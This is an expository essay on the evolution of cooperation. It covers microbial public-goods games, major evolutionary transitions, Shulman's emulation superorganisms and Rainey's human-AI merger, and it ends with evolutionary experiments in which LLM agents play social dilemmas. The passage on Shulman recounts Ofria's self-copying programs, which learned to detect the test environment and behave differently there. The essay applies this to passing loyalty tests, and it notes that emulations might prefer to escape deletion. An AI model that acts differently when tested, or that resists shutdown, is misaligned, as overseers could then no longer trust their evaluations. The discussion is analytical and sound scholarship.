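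dx/dt = N x(1 − x)[(g₁ − g₂)/N + f₁ − f₂]

If g₁ equals g₂, the first term in the bracket is zero and the replicator equation gives the right outcome. If they differ, the difference matters more in small populations than in large ones. We then cannot predict the outcome from the equation for x alone, because N changes too.

Tarnita and Traulsen give an example with the payoffs R = −3, S = −5, T = 1 and P = −4. Most are negative because crowding slows growth. Since T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With equal growth rates, defectors take over.

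Now let g₂ be 1. A population of defectors stops growing at N = 1/4, where a rare cooperator grows at rate g₁ − 5/4. Cooperators can therefore survive if g₁ is above 1.25, meaning they grow more than 25% faster than defectors on their own. If g₁ is 2, the population settles at N = 8/17 with 37.5% cooperators.

The same result follows from a game with adjusted payoffs. At N = 8/17, the first term in the bracket is 2.125. Adding it to the cooperators' payoffs makes R − T equal to −1.875 and S − P equal to 1.125, which gives a snowdrift game with an equilibrium at 37.5% cooperators. A game can therefore include differences in growth rates as long as population size stays constant, but its payoffs change when population size does.

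This explains why a game was an adequate model of the first yeast experiments, where each round began at the same density, but not of the later ones, where density varied. Gore and colleagues had also counted the sugar that producers keep for themselves when calculating payoffs, and had called the result a snowdrift game. The objection therefore applies more to the original expectation that free riders would win than to Gore and colleagues' explanation of why free riders did not.

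The standard Lotka–Volterra equations do not fully describe the yeast either. In the version that Tarnita and Traulsen use, a type that can grow on its own can do so however few cells it starts with. These equations therefore cannot reproduce Sanchez and Gore's finding that pure cultures of producers survive above a certain density and die out below it. Sanchez and Gore's own model adds a threshold density of producers, above which all cells grow faster. Tarnita and Traulsen acknowledge that their equations would not have predicted the exact outcome, but say that coexistence would have been among the expected possibilities.

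Evidence from wild yeast also supports their argument. Meadows (2010) reports in *The Upside of Slackers* that only about a tenth of yeast strains make no invertase. These strains might be free riders, but Tarnita and Traulsen cite work on a related wild yeast in which adaptation to different sucrose levels explains the variation in invertase production better than social conflict does.

The *Myxococcus* experiments partly support the objection. A strain that forms few spores on its own violates the assumption of equal growth, so its fate depends on population size as well as on its share of the population. But "free rider" is a fair description of a strain that does badly alone but better than cooperators in a mixture.

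A population crash alone does not show free riding, however. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, mixed nine natural strains in pairs. All nine formed spores well on their own, but in most pairs the strains harmed each other and total spore production fell, in some cases until the whole population died out. Without tests of each strain alone, these extinctions could have looked like the result of cheating.

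Toxicity and growth rates explain the results of the *E. coli* experiment without any concept of cooperation. Tarnita and Traulsen also use their equations to examine how such a cycle could arise. If all three types grow equally fast on their own, one of the first two eliminates the other before the third arrives. If their growth rates differ enough, the first two can coexist until then. Kerr and colleagues added all three strains at the start, so their experiment does not test this.

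Tarnita and Traulsen also apply their objection to siderophores, the iron-binding molecules in the bacterial test of relatedness, because producers keep part of the benefit. They add that models of small populations and networks usually make the same assumption about growth rates. The network condition b/c > k, for example, assumes that cooperators and defectors would do equally well without the game. Cooperators with an advantage outside the game may survive below that threshold, and those with a disadvantage may die out above it.

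## When separate organisms become one

The microbes in these experiments cooperate and exploit one another, but each cell is still a separate organism. A single yeast cell in fresh food can found a new population. Liver cells also descend from cells that once lived alone, but a liver cell's line now ends when the body dies, and its genes reach the next generation only through that body's eggs or sperm.

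In a major evolutionary transition, individuals that used to reproduce independently join together and can afterwards reproduce only as a whole. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) counts about eight such transitions in the history of life. Genes joined to form genomes, cells to form bodies, and insects to form colonies in which most members raise the queen's young instead of their own. In another, a bacterium came to live inside a different kind of cell. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells.

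In a transition, individuals first form a group, and then something removes most of the conflict within it. Many groups never reach the second step. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, point out that not all cooperative groups are on their way to a transition. Long-tailed tits that feed other birds' chicks, for example, still breed in separate pairs.

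### Starting from a single cell

Most animals begin life as one cell, so the cells in their bodies are as closely related as possible. In groups founded by n random cells, relatedness averages 1/n, and the same fraction of the variation in behaviour lies between groups. With ten founders, the other 90% lies within groups, where selection favours free riders. When a group has only one founder, a free rider's companions are all free riders too, so it has nobody to exploit, and Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c.

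Cells mutate as they divide, so relatedness within a body falls slightly below 1 during its life. A free-riding mutant can spread through the body where it arises, and some of its copies may get into the eggs. But each of those eggs grows into a body of mutants with no cooperators to live off. Starting each generation from a single cell therefore keeps separating free riders from cooperators.

Other organisms form when free-living cells come together. The amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* can live alone in the soil for many generations. When they starve, they gather into a fruiting body, where some die to form a stalk that lifts the others' spores. Cells that gather this way may be unrelated.

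Fisher, Cornwallis and West compared 168 species. In 149 of them, new cells stay with their parent cell, so each group is a clone. In the other 19, groups form when separate cells come together. Nine of the 12 lineages whose cells stay together had produced species that can complete their life cycle only as multicellular organisms, but none of the five whose cells come together had. If the way groups form made no difference, all nine would fall among those 12 lineages only about once in 110 cases. The difference was also significant in the team's own test, which allows for shared ancestry.

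Species that stay together also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had about a hundred times as many cells per group, but this difference was not statistically significant because group sizes vary so much and multicellular life has evolved only a few times.

The comparison does not prove that relatedness is the cause. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, set out to test a 1998 hypothesis that cells more often stay together in water and more often come together on land. If so, life on land might have limited the groups that come together. Relatedness in such groups can also reach 0.98, so their cells are sometimes almost as alike as clones.

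Lifetime monogamy has a similar effect in insects. Suppose a young female can either breed or help her mother breed. If her parents mate only with each other, she is on average as closely related to a new sibling as to her own offspring (r = 1/2). Helping then spreads if it adds more than one sibling for each offspring she gives up. If her mother mates with a new male, the new young are half-siblings (r = 1/4), so helping must add more than two. Fisher and colleagues regard strict monogamy in sexual animals and clonal growth in cells as equivalent conditions for a major transition.

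### Snowflake yeast

All known transitions to multicellular life happened in the distant past, so researchers have tried to produce new ones. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues grew ten populations of single-celled yeast in shaken tubes. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom 1% of the liquid to fresh medium. After the first week, they replaced the wait with a brief spin in a centrifuge. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so both methods favoured cells that stuck together.

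After 60 transfers, branched clusters shaped like snowflakes dominated all ten populations. They had a 34% fitness advantage over single cells under selection for sinking, but seemed to have a disadvantage of about 10% without it.

The change can be genetically simple. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, losing one gene, *ACE2*, leaves daughter cells attached to their mothers. As a cluster grows, strain breaks off a branch, which becomes a new cluster. Every cell in the branch descends from the cell at its base, so each new cluster has passed through a single-cell stage. Because the shape of the cluster already keeps relatedness among its cells close to 1, the yeast evolved no special defence against free riders.

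Selection then acted on the clusters. Ratcliff and colleagues gave some populations only five minutes to sink, and after 35 more transfers their clusters grew to more than twice the ancestral size before reproducing. In another test, large clusters evolved a higher rate of cell death, though dead cells never made up more than 2% of a cluster. Dead cells act as weak links where branches can break off, so a cluster produces more and relatively smaller offspring. The dead cells leave no descendants, but their death helps genetically identical cells reproduce.

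*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment that ran for 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In all five populations that could not use oxygen, clusters became visible to the naked eye, and the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000. The branches of each cluster had become entangled, which held it together even when links between cells broke. The team mixed red and green versions of one evolved strain to check whether separate clusters were merging, and all 70 clusters it examined were a single colour. Populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic, so selection for size was not enough by itself to produce large clusters.

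Snowflake yeast has not completed the transition to a single organism as the ancestors of animals did. When Ratcliff and colleagues separated the cells of a cluster with enzymes, each cell grew into a new cluster. Almost any living cell in a cluster can still found a new line, which most cells in an animal cannot do.

### Staying together and coming together in the same species

In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of forming a group in yeast, so that differences between natural species would not affect the comparison. They engineered one strain to grow as snowflakes and another to make a sticky protein that clumped separate cells into "flocs". They then kept 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, selecting every day for fast growth and then for fast sinking. At the end, they competed the evolved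 yeast against its ancestor.

| | Snowflakes | Flocs |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking speed compared with the ancestor's | 1.3 times | 12 times |
| Fitness gain during growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Fitness gain during sinking | 28% | 3% (not significant) |
| Assortment of evolved and ancestral cells | 1 | 0.06 |

Assortment is 1 if evolved and ancestral cells never share a group and 0 if they mix at random. The flocs sank much faster than before, but this gave them almost no advantage over their ancestor, because evolved cells that form larger clumps also pick up ancestral cells, which then sink just as fast. Cooperators face the same problem when agents meet at random, because everyone receives the benefit. Selection therefore acted mainly on single floc cells, which divided faster, whereas in snowflakes it acted mainly on whole groups.

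The way snowflakes form groups also has a drawback, because it confines a useful new mutation to a few clusters, which may be lost by chance. The descendants of a mutant floc cell can spread among many groups.

Some groups combine both methods. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* (Driscoll and Travisano, 2017) describes yeast whose permanent clusters also join up loosely. The joined clusters do better than solitary ones, but fast-growing single cells can free ride on them. *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity* (Oszoli and Zachar, 2024) presents a computer model in which groups that come together can sustain cooperation without kin selection. Coming together is therefore compatible with cooperation, though no lineage in the comparison of 168 species had made a complete transition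 that way.

### Cancer and policing

Starting from a single cell cannot keep a large body free of mutants. Suppose a free-riding mutation occurs once in 10 million cell divisions. A body of 10 trillion cells takes at least about 10 trillion divisions to build, so the mutation will arise about a million times.

*Public Goods Games in Disease Evolution and Spread* (Morison, Fic and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that treat cancer cells as free riders on the healthy body. Tumours also contain free riders, because many cancer cells release growth factors that neighbouring cells can use without making them. Cells that make a growth factor can coexist with cells that don't, as in the yeast that shared sugar. In one experiment, adding cancer cells engineered not to make a growth factor slowed the tumour cells' growth.

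Most cancers die with the body they arise in, so their success lasts one generation. A few have outlived it. Tasmanian devils, for example, pass a facial cancer to one another by biting, and its cells have survived for decades after the death of the animal they arose in. In most animals, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm separate from the others early in development, so mutant cells elsewhere in the body cannot pass into the next generation. Mammals also have mechanisms that limit the spread of cancerous cells, and biologists compare these mechanisms to policing in insect colonies.

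Honeybee workers police one another by eating eggs that other workers lay. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. The probability that a male carries a given gene of a worker's is 1/2 if he is her own son and 1/4 if he is the queen's. If the queen has mated equally with k males, the average probability for another worker's son is 1/8 + 1/(4k). With one mate this is 3/8, so a worker would pass on more of her genes by raising other workers' sons than by raising the queen's. With ten mates it is 0.15, so selection favours workers that remove other workers' eggs and leave the queen's. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

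Less related workers can therefore have a stronger reason to police. This is compatible with the role of monogamy because monogamy and policing matter at different stages. High relatedness from monogamy probably allowed colonies of helpers to evolve. Once workers have lost the ability to mate and live alone, policing can keep the colony united even if relatedness falls.

### Fusion and the barriers against it

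A group of clones can also lose its unity by merging with a genetically different group. The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* grows as a network of threads, and networks that touch can fuse. Cell nuclei then move through the shared network, so nuclei from different founders compete to get into its spores.

In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) grew eight lines of a strain that fuses freely and eight of a mutant that cannot fuse. For 31 rounds, they spread spores densely on fresh medium, let them grow and collected the new spores. Spore production did not change significantly in the lines that could not fuse. In the lines that fused, it fell to about a third on average, and all eight contained cheating mutants. Two of these mutants produced about 7 and 64 times fewer spores than their ancestor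 when grown alone, but did well when mixed with it.

Five years later, *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus* (Grum-Grzhimaylo, Bastiaans and colleagues, 2021) reported that the cheats in all eight lines had mutations in genes needed for fusion. These mutants hardly ever start a fusion, but normal threads fuse with them. The fused network feeds all its members. Threads with many mutant nuclei make fewer connections within it, so they are more likely to grow upwards and form spores. A mutant that lacked one of these genes gained an advantage only when it made up less than about 30% of the mixture. Above that, the network broke into patches, and patches of normal fungus produced more spores. Cheats and cooperators coexisted in seven of the eight lines.

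The mutant does not always win even when it can mix with the normal strain. *Permissiveness and competition within and between Neurospora crassa syncytia* reports pairings in which the normal strain took over, probably because its colonies fused with one another and excluded the mutant.

Wild *Neurospora* has defences that the laboratory lines lacked. *Fungal social barriers* (Gonçalves and Glass, 2020) describes several recognition systems that prevent genetically different individuals from fusing. Sometimes the threads join first and the fused cells then die. Grum-Grzhimaylo and colleagues found that their mutant had no advantage over incompatible normal strains.

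Colonial animals have similar barriers. The star sea squirt lives in colonies whose members share a system of blood vessels, and neighbouring colonies fuse only if they share a version of a particular recognition gene. After fusion, cells from one colony can take over the production of eggs and sperm in the other. Fusion avoids a fight and produces a larger individual, which may survive better, yet Bastiaans and colleagues note that the vast majority of organisms that can fuse have some form of recognition. Selection for unity within an organism therefore also favours barriers to fusing with others.

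### Ant supercolonies

Argentine ants still have such barriers between supercolonies, but appear to have lost them between nests of the same supercolony. Humans have carried the ants from South America to much of the world. In 2002, Tatiana Giraud, Jes Pedersen and Laurent Keller described a supercolony in southern Europe that stretches about 6,000 kilometres from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Workers from nests at opposite ends do not fight when researchers put them together, but they do fight ants from a second supercolony in Catalonia.

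Each nest has many queens, and ants move between nests, so nestmates are hardly more closely related to each other than to ants from distant parts of the supercolony. A worker mostly raises young that are no more likely to share her genes than their competitors are. Selection would therefore have little power to remove genes that make workers less helpful.

Biologists disagree about how long supercolonies can last. All members of a supercolony are relatives when compared with ants from other supercolonies, so competition between supercolonies could favour helpful workers. But this requires supercolonies to compete often and replace one another. When one covers most of a coast, nearly all competition is within it. Heikki Helanterä and colleagues argued in 2009 that supercolonies are families that have kept their cooperative behaviour while growing too large for selection to maintain it. They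 pointed out that species that form supercolonies sit on scattered, short branches of the ant family tree, as expected if they usually die out early. A supercolony can still spread across a continent before any decline begins.

### Partners of different species

Relatedness cannot explain how the mitochondrion arose, because the bacterium and its host belonged to different branches of life. The biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes a probable sequence in which the two began as loose associates and evolved against each other for a long time. Eventually one lived inside the other and they reproduced together, so selection acted on the pair.

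A simple model shows the effect of joint reproduction. Let v be the probability that a host's offspring inherits its bacterium. A bacterium that gives up c new hosts it could have infected, so that its own host leaves b more offspring, comes out ahead if

vb > c

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with inheritance in place of relatedness. If v is 0, the bacterium gains nothing by helping the host. If v is 1 and infection is impossible, the bacterium can leave descendants only through its host's offspring.

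Some conflict survives even here. Mitochondria still have their own genes, which most plants pass on through seeds but not pollen. In many plant species, mitochondrial mutations that stop the plant from making pollen have spread, and genes in the cell nucleus have evolved that restore pollen production.

### Superorganisms of copied minds

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applies this biology to minds that exist as software. A whole brain emulation would be a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one, but anyone who had such a program could copy it like any other file. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expects competition to produce such groups, for the following reasons:

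1. Copies of one saved emulation start with the same skills, values and loyalties.
2. If they accept deletion, an employer can save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for a short task, delete it and start a fresh one. This might raise output several times over.
3. Deleting copies after a limited time also stops their values from drifting apart.
4. Cheap copying pushes wages down to the cost of running an emulation. Even a modest advantage in productivity then lets one lineage outbid the others for computers.
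5. Lineages that distrust one another can enforce treaties through joint inspection teams, with copies from each side. Enough such treaties could produce a singleton.

Biological evidence supports the idea that being identical helps organisms cooperate, but identity alone is not enough. Three of the 12 clonal lineages in the comparison of species never became fully dependent on group life. The cells of a body help one another because selection has favoured this over many generations. But two new copies of a person who cares mainly about surviving would each want to be the one that keeps running.

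Shulman therefore relies on people whose beliefs or values make deletion acceptable. Some might see deletion as losing a day's memories, as long as another copy continues. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Others might accept deletion the way soldiers accept death for their country. Employers can select such people if they exist.

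The dying cells of snowflake yeast are a small-scale precedent for deleting copies of an emulation. Very few of the yeast cells die this way, whereas Shulman's scheme deletes nearly every copy, much as nearly all of an animal's cells die without descendants. The lineage loses little because the saved state remains. Unlike cells, however, emulations can object, and Shulman acknowledges that self-concerned ones would rather escape.

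Resets would work like a single-cell stage, but more thoroughly, because an unaltered file contains nothing that happened after the save, whereas an egg can carry a mutation that arose during the parent's life. But emulations also need to learn. Shulman suggests saving new states after training and testing thousands or millions of altered copies to find the best templates for the next generation. Each new template can carry a change in values, just as an egg can carry a mutation. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues note in *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles?* that cheating mutants can arise even among genetically identical cells.

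Shulman would test copies thoroughly for loyalty, but selection can also favour the ability to pass tests. Rainey recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with self-copying programs. Ofria moved each mutant to a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that recognised the test environment, paused their copying there and resumed it afterwards. Ofria then varied the test at random, and the programs evolved ways to hedge against the uncertainty. These programs were far simpler than an emulated brain. The result applies to Shulman's plan only where test scores decide which varying copies become templates, because copies of one fixed state have no variation for selection to act on.

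The argument about competition is sound if all lineages need the same computers and one stays ahead. A lineage that grows 10% more than the rest in each round would go from one millionth of the total to half of it in 145 rounds. But lineages with different skills might each have the advantage in their own line of work, so several superorganisms could coexist. Shulman adds that regulation within one country might fail, because countries that allowed superorganisms could gain an economic or military lead.

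Joint inspection has a partial counterpart in honeybees, where workers with different fathers remove one another's eggs. But these workers share a nest and a queen, and checking for eggs is much easier than checking intentions. Fungal lineages usually keep strangers out, and the *Neurospora* experiment shows what can happen when they don't. To address this danger, Shulman's proposal would limit inspectors to short, public messages, let each raise the alarm independently, and erase whatever they had learned about the other side through regular resets, which have no equivalent in living organisms.

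Each lineage in a singleton formed this way would keep its own saved states and aims, so the singleton would not be a single organism. It would depend on the inspectors to hold it together. Shulman thinks superorganisms make a singleton easier to create, which lowers the risk of endless competition but raises the risk of permanent rule by a group with bad values.

### A transition between humans and AI

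Rainey considers a merger between people and AI systems, using the mitochondrion as his model. He argues that in all major transitions, selection can act on groups only if they reproduce, vary and resemble their parents, so selection among groups cannot explain how they first acquired these properties. He proposes that outside conditions, which he calls scaffolds, can impose them.

For people and AI, the scaffold could be a social rule. Suppose that whenever people have a child, they must pass on a device carrying a copy of what their personal AI systems have learned. Families and their AI systems would then reproduce together, and selection could favour pairs that do well as pairs. Rainey expects each side to become more dependent on the other until the rule is no longer necessary. He worries that humans would become the subordinate partner, as the bacterium did.

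His premise about scaffolds may not hold for groups of clones. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* finds that such groups substantially resemble their parent groups as soon as they form, without further evolution. Snowflake yeast also reproduced as clusters from the start, although the experimenters supplied the conditions that favoured clusters. But people and AI systems are not copies of each other, so a child is not born with its parents' AI system, and some rule or custom would have to pass it on.

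Families would have to follow such a custom reliably for a long time. Even if every child inherited the family's AI system, and one type of pairing left 5% more children than the rest, that type would take about 94 generations to grow from 1% of families to half. At 25 years per generation, that is more than 2,300 years. Software changes within months, and one family can copy another's AI system without having any children.

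Easy copying of AI systems between families corresponds to a low v in the model of the bacterium and its host. Selection would then favour systems that spread well from user to user, whether or not they helped a family raise children. A useful system might still spread widely because people choose it, but it would remain a separate lineage with many users rather than become half of a new organism.

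## Selection among language-model agents

Shulman's and Rainey's arguments concern arrangements that do not yet exist, but researchers can already have hundreds of language models play the games described above. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt. It becomes an agent when its replies count as actions, such as contributing money to a pool or keeping it.

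Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Researchers explain a game to the models. Each model either chooses a move in every round or writes a complete strategy in advance.
2. The resulting agents play one another and collect payoffs.
3. Agents that earn more leave more copies, or others imitate them.
4. The researchers repeat this over many generations and track the share of each type.

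What spreads varies by experiment, and can be the wording of a prompt, a general instruction such as "be selfish", or the choice of one company's model over another's. The models themselves stay the same, so selection only changes which models and instructions are in use.

### An early result that depended on the model

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play a donor game, in which one agent can give something up so that another gains more. An agent's reputation could affect whether it received help. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), the more successful half of each generation survived and advised newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on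 GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The experiment does not establish why cooperation changed. Generous agents may have earned more and so passed on more advice. But a model might instead write a slightly more generous strategy each time it receives advice, whoever the advice comes from. In the Price equation, the first process is selection and the second is change during copying. Separating them requires a comparison run without selection, which this experiment did not have.

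### Pairs that meet many times

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, avoided this problem by collecting all the strategies before selection began. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and had ChatGPT-4o turn each one into a short program. Every simulated agent had one of the three attitudes and played a randomly chosen strategy of that kind in each match. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Agents then reproduced by the Moran process until only one attitude remained.

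Aggressive agents usually did badly because most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, two cooperative agents earned 2.99 each per round and two aggressive agents earned 1.56 each. When an aggressive agent met a cooperative one, they earned 1.42 and 1.41 respectively, so the aggressor gained almost nothing from its partner's willingness to cooperate. These payoffs form a stag hunt, like those of tit-for-tat against constant defection. Selection favours cooperation once cooperative agents exceed about 9% of the population, and a population that starts with equal numbers of both is well above that level.

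Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and then, in *Not a Monolith* (2026), with four from Chinese companies. The table shows the percentage of runs that aggressive agents won when the models received the simplest prompt. Each population had 12 agents. By chance alone, aggressive agents would win 33% of runs that start with equal numbers and 67% of runs that start with 8 aggressive agents. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

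| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 |

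Without errors, selection worked against aggression for every model in the table. Errors helped aggressive agents, and for three of the models, aggressive agents won more often than chance would predict. This is probably because one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations under tit-for-tat, as described earlier. At this error rate, at least one of the two players makes a mistake in 19% of rounds.

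The models differed more by company than by region. In runs with an equal start and no errors, the four Chinese models ranged from 1% to 9% and the four newer Western ones from 2% to 14%, but both groups averaged 5%.

Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that cooperative agents won more runs than either neutral or aggressive agents in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the first paper, and in 6 of 12 in the second. These counts mean little, because cooperative and neutral agents behave almost identically in many of the combinations, and which of them wins is then a matter of chance. When a different model turned a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code, the count for the second paper rose from 6 to 9, while the aggressive agents' share with the simplest prompt changed by at most 4 percentage points.

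Strategies labelled "aggressive" do not always behave aggressively. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated in 63% of rounds with cooperative partners and in 41% of rounds with each other. Some prompts asked the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of runs that aggressive agents won from 2% to 23%. But when two of these rewritten aggressive agents played each other, each earned 2.43 per round, compared with 1.00 for two of the original ones and 3 for full cooperation. A takeover by the rewritten strategies would therefore do much less damage than a takeover by the original ones.

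In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several kinds of network. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which spread and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted in all three languages and on every kind of network, although its stability depended heavily on the language and the network. The agents met repeatedly and were connected in a network, two conditions that often favour cooperation in the mathematical models.

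### Hundreds of users in larger groups

In a repeated game between two players, each can respond to the other's defection. This is harder when many agents share a resource. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of AI assistants that all use the same online service. If too many of them make heavy demands, the service slows down for everyone, and no assistant knows which of the others are responsible.

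The team tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, every model wrote 512 "Collective" strategies in response to words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 "Selfish" ones in response to words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". The same model then turned each strategy into a program. Games lasted 20 rounds, and players learned only how many of the others had cooperated.

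- The public goods game works as described earlier, but nobody can stay out. Each contribution is 1 unit per round, and the pool doubles.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Contributing costs 1 unit.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator, and if everyone defects in the first round, nothing is left.

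The team then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user's agent played at least four games in random groups. Each user was then compared with one other user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. The probability of copying was 50% when both had earned the same and could not exceed 73%, so chance played a large part. A user who switched received a new random strategy of the chosen type, because users in this simulation know one another's instructions but not the resulting programs. Users also occasionally changed their model or attitude at random.

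The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled so that 0 is the lowest total the game allows and 100 is the highest.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65 | 57 | 91 |
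| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4 | 23 | 15 |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over most of the population in all three games, and welfare collapsed. The score of 23 in the collective-risk game is slightly worse than the 24 that a group of 64 gets when nobody contributes. The lowest possible score occurs when the group falls one contributor short, because all the contributions are then wasted.

In groups of 4, many users remained Collective in the public goods and common-pool games, but few did in the collective-risk game. Welfare was higher than in large groups in all three games, and much higher in the first two.

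### How much the rules decide in advance

The public goods game multiplies contributions by 2 regardless of group size. For each unit it contributes, an agent gets back 2/4, or 0.5, in a group of 4, but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64. The agent's net loss per unit nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97, while the total benefit to the group stays at 2.

The other two games change similarly as groups grow. In the collective-risk game, contributing benefits a player only if their unit takes the group over the threshold. If every other player contributes with probability 1/2, this happens 38% of the time in a group of 4 and 10% of the time in a group of 64, so the expected return on a 1-unit contribution falls from 0.75 to 0.2. In the common-pool game, a lone defector reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of 4 but by less than 1% in a group of 64, so its overuse harms it much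 less in the larger group.

Larger groups therefore face stronger incentives to defect, whatever kind of agent plays. To test the effect of size alone, researchers could raise the public goods multiplier to 32 in groups of 64, which would keep a contributor's own return at 0.5. Willis and colleagues varied the strength of selection and the number of games per generation, but not the multiplier. A fixed multiplier suits their example of an overloaded service, where each user bears a smaller share of the harm it causes as the number of users grows. Free software does not lose value to the person who wrote it when more people use it, so a fixed multiplier does not suit that case.

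Willis and colleagues suggest that competition between groups explains the better results in groups of four. Some small groups consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and these groups earn more. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective on average, compared with practically no groups of 64.

This is probably not the whole explanation. In randomly formed groups of 4, an agent that always contributes earns on average 0.5 less per round than one that never does, even counting the lucky groups in which everyone contributes. The results also hardly changed when agents played 16 games per generation, which evens out such luck.

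Strategies' ability to react to other players probably matters too. A typical Collective strategy for the public goods game keeps contributing as long as about half of the group does. In a group of 4, one more defector can bring the share of contributors below that level and end the others' cooperation. In a group of 64, one more defector rarely makes a difference, so free riding usually has no consequences for the free rider.

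This would also explain why cooperation did better in the experiments with pairs. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the way selection works causes the contrast. But Willis and colleagues used the same 512 users and the same copying rule for both group sizes, so the number of players in each game is enough to produce such a difference.

Outcomes depended on the model as well as the rules, because the models behaved differently under the same instructions. In public goods groups where every strategy was Selfish, Gemini's agents maintained fairly high welfare, while GPT's came close to universal defection. When the team made selection four times stronger in the common-pool game with groups of 4, Gemini's Selfish strategies spread to 87% of users, yet welfare was 94 because these strategies were restrained enough to preserve the stock, despite their selfish instructions. By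 contrast, common-pool groups of 64 that used nothing but Gemini's Collective strategies reached a welfare of only about 50.

### When a population is a single group

A larger population can have the opposite effect from larger groups. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play a collective-risk game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, then with probability p everyone lost whatever they had kept.

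The team recorded payoffs at tables with each pair of models, then calculated which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the whole population was a single table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last.

Suppose the Qwen agent pays 18 units at a table with five agents that run on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always paid exactly 20. The pool reaches 118 and misses the target. If p is 0.9, the Qwen agent's expected payoff is 2.2, compared with the 20 it would have kept if it had paid 2 more units. But each Gemini agent's expected payoff is only 2, so the Qwen agent still has the highest at the table. At this level of risk, groups under selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random.

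In a population of 30 agents seated at random tables, Qwen agents earn 2.2 and compete with Gemini agents that earn 20 at other tables. Selection then favoured Gemini when p was 0.5 or 0.9, and this change already occurred in populations of seven or eight agents. As with spite between groups, selection favours harming oneself to harm others only if those others are a large share of one's competitors. When p was 0.1, selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

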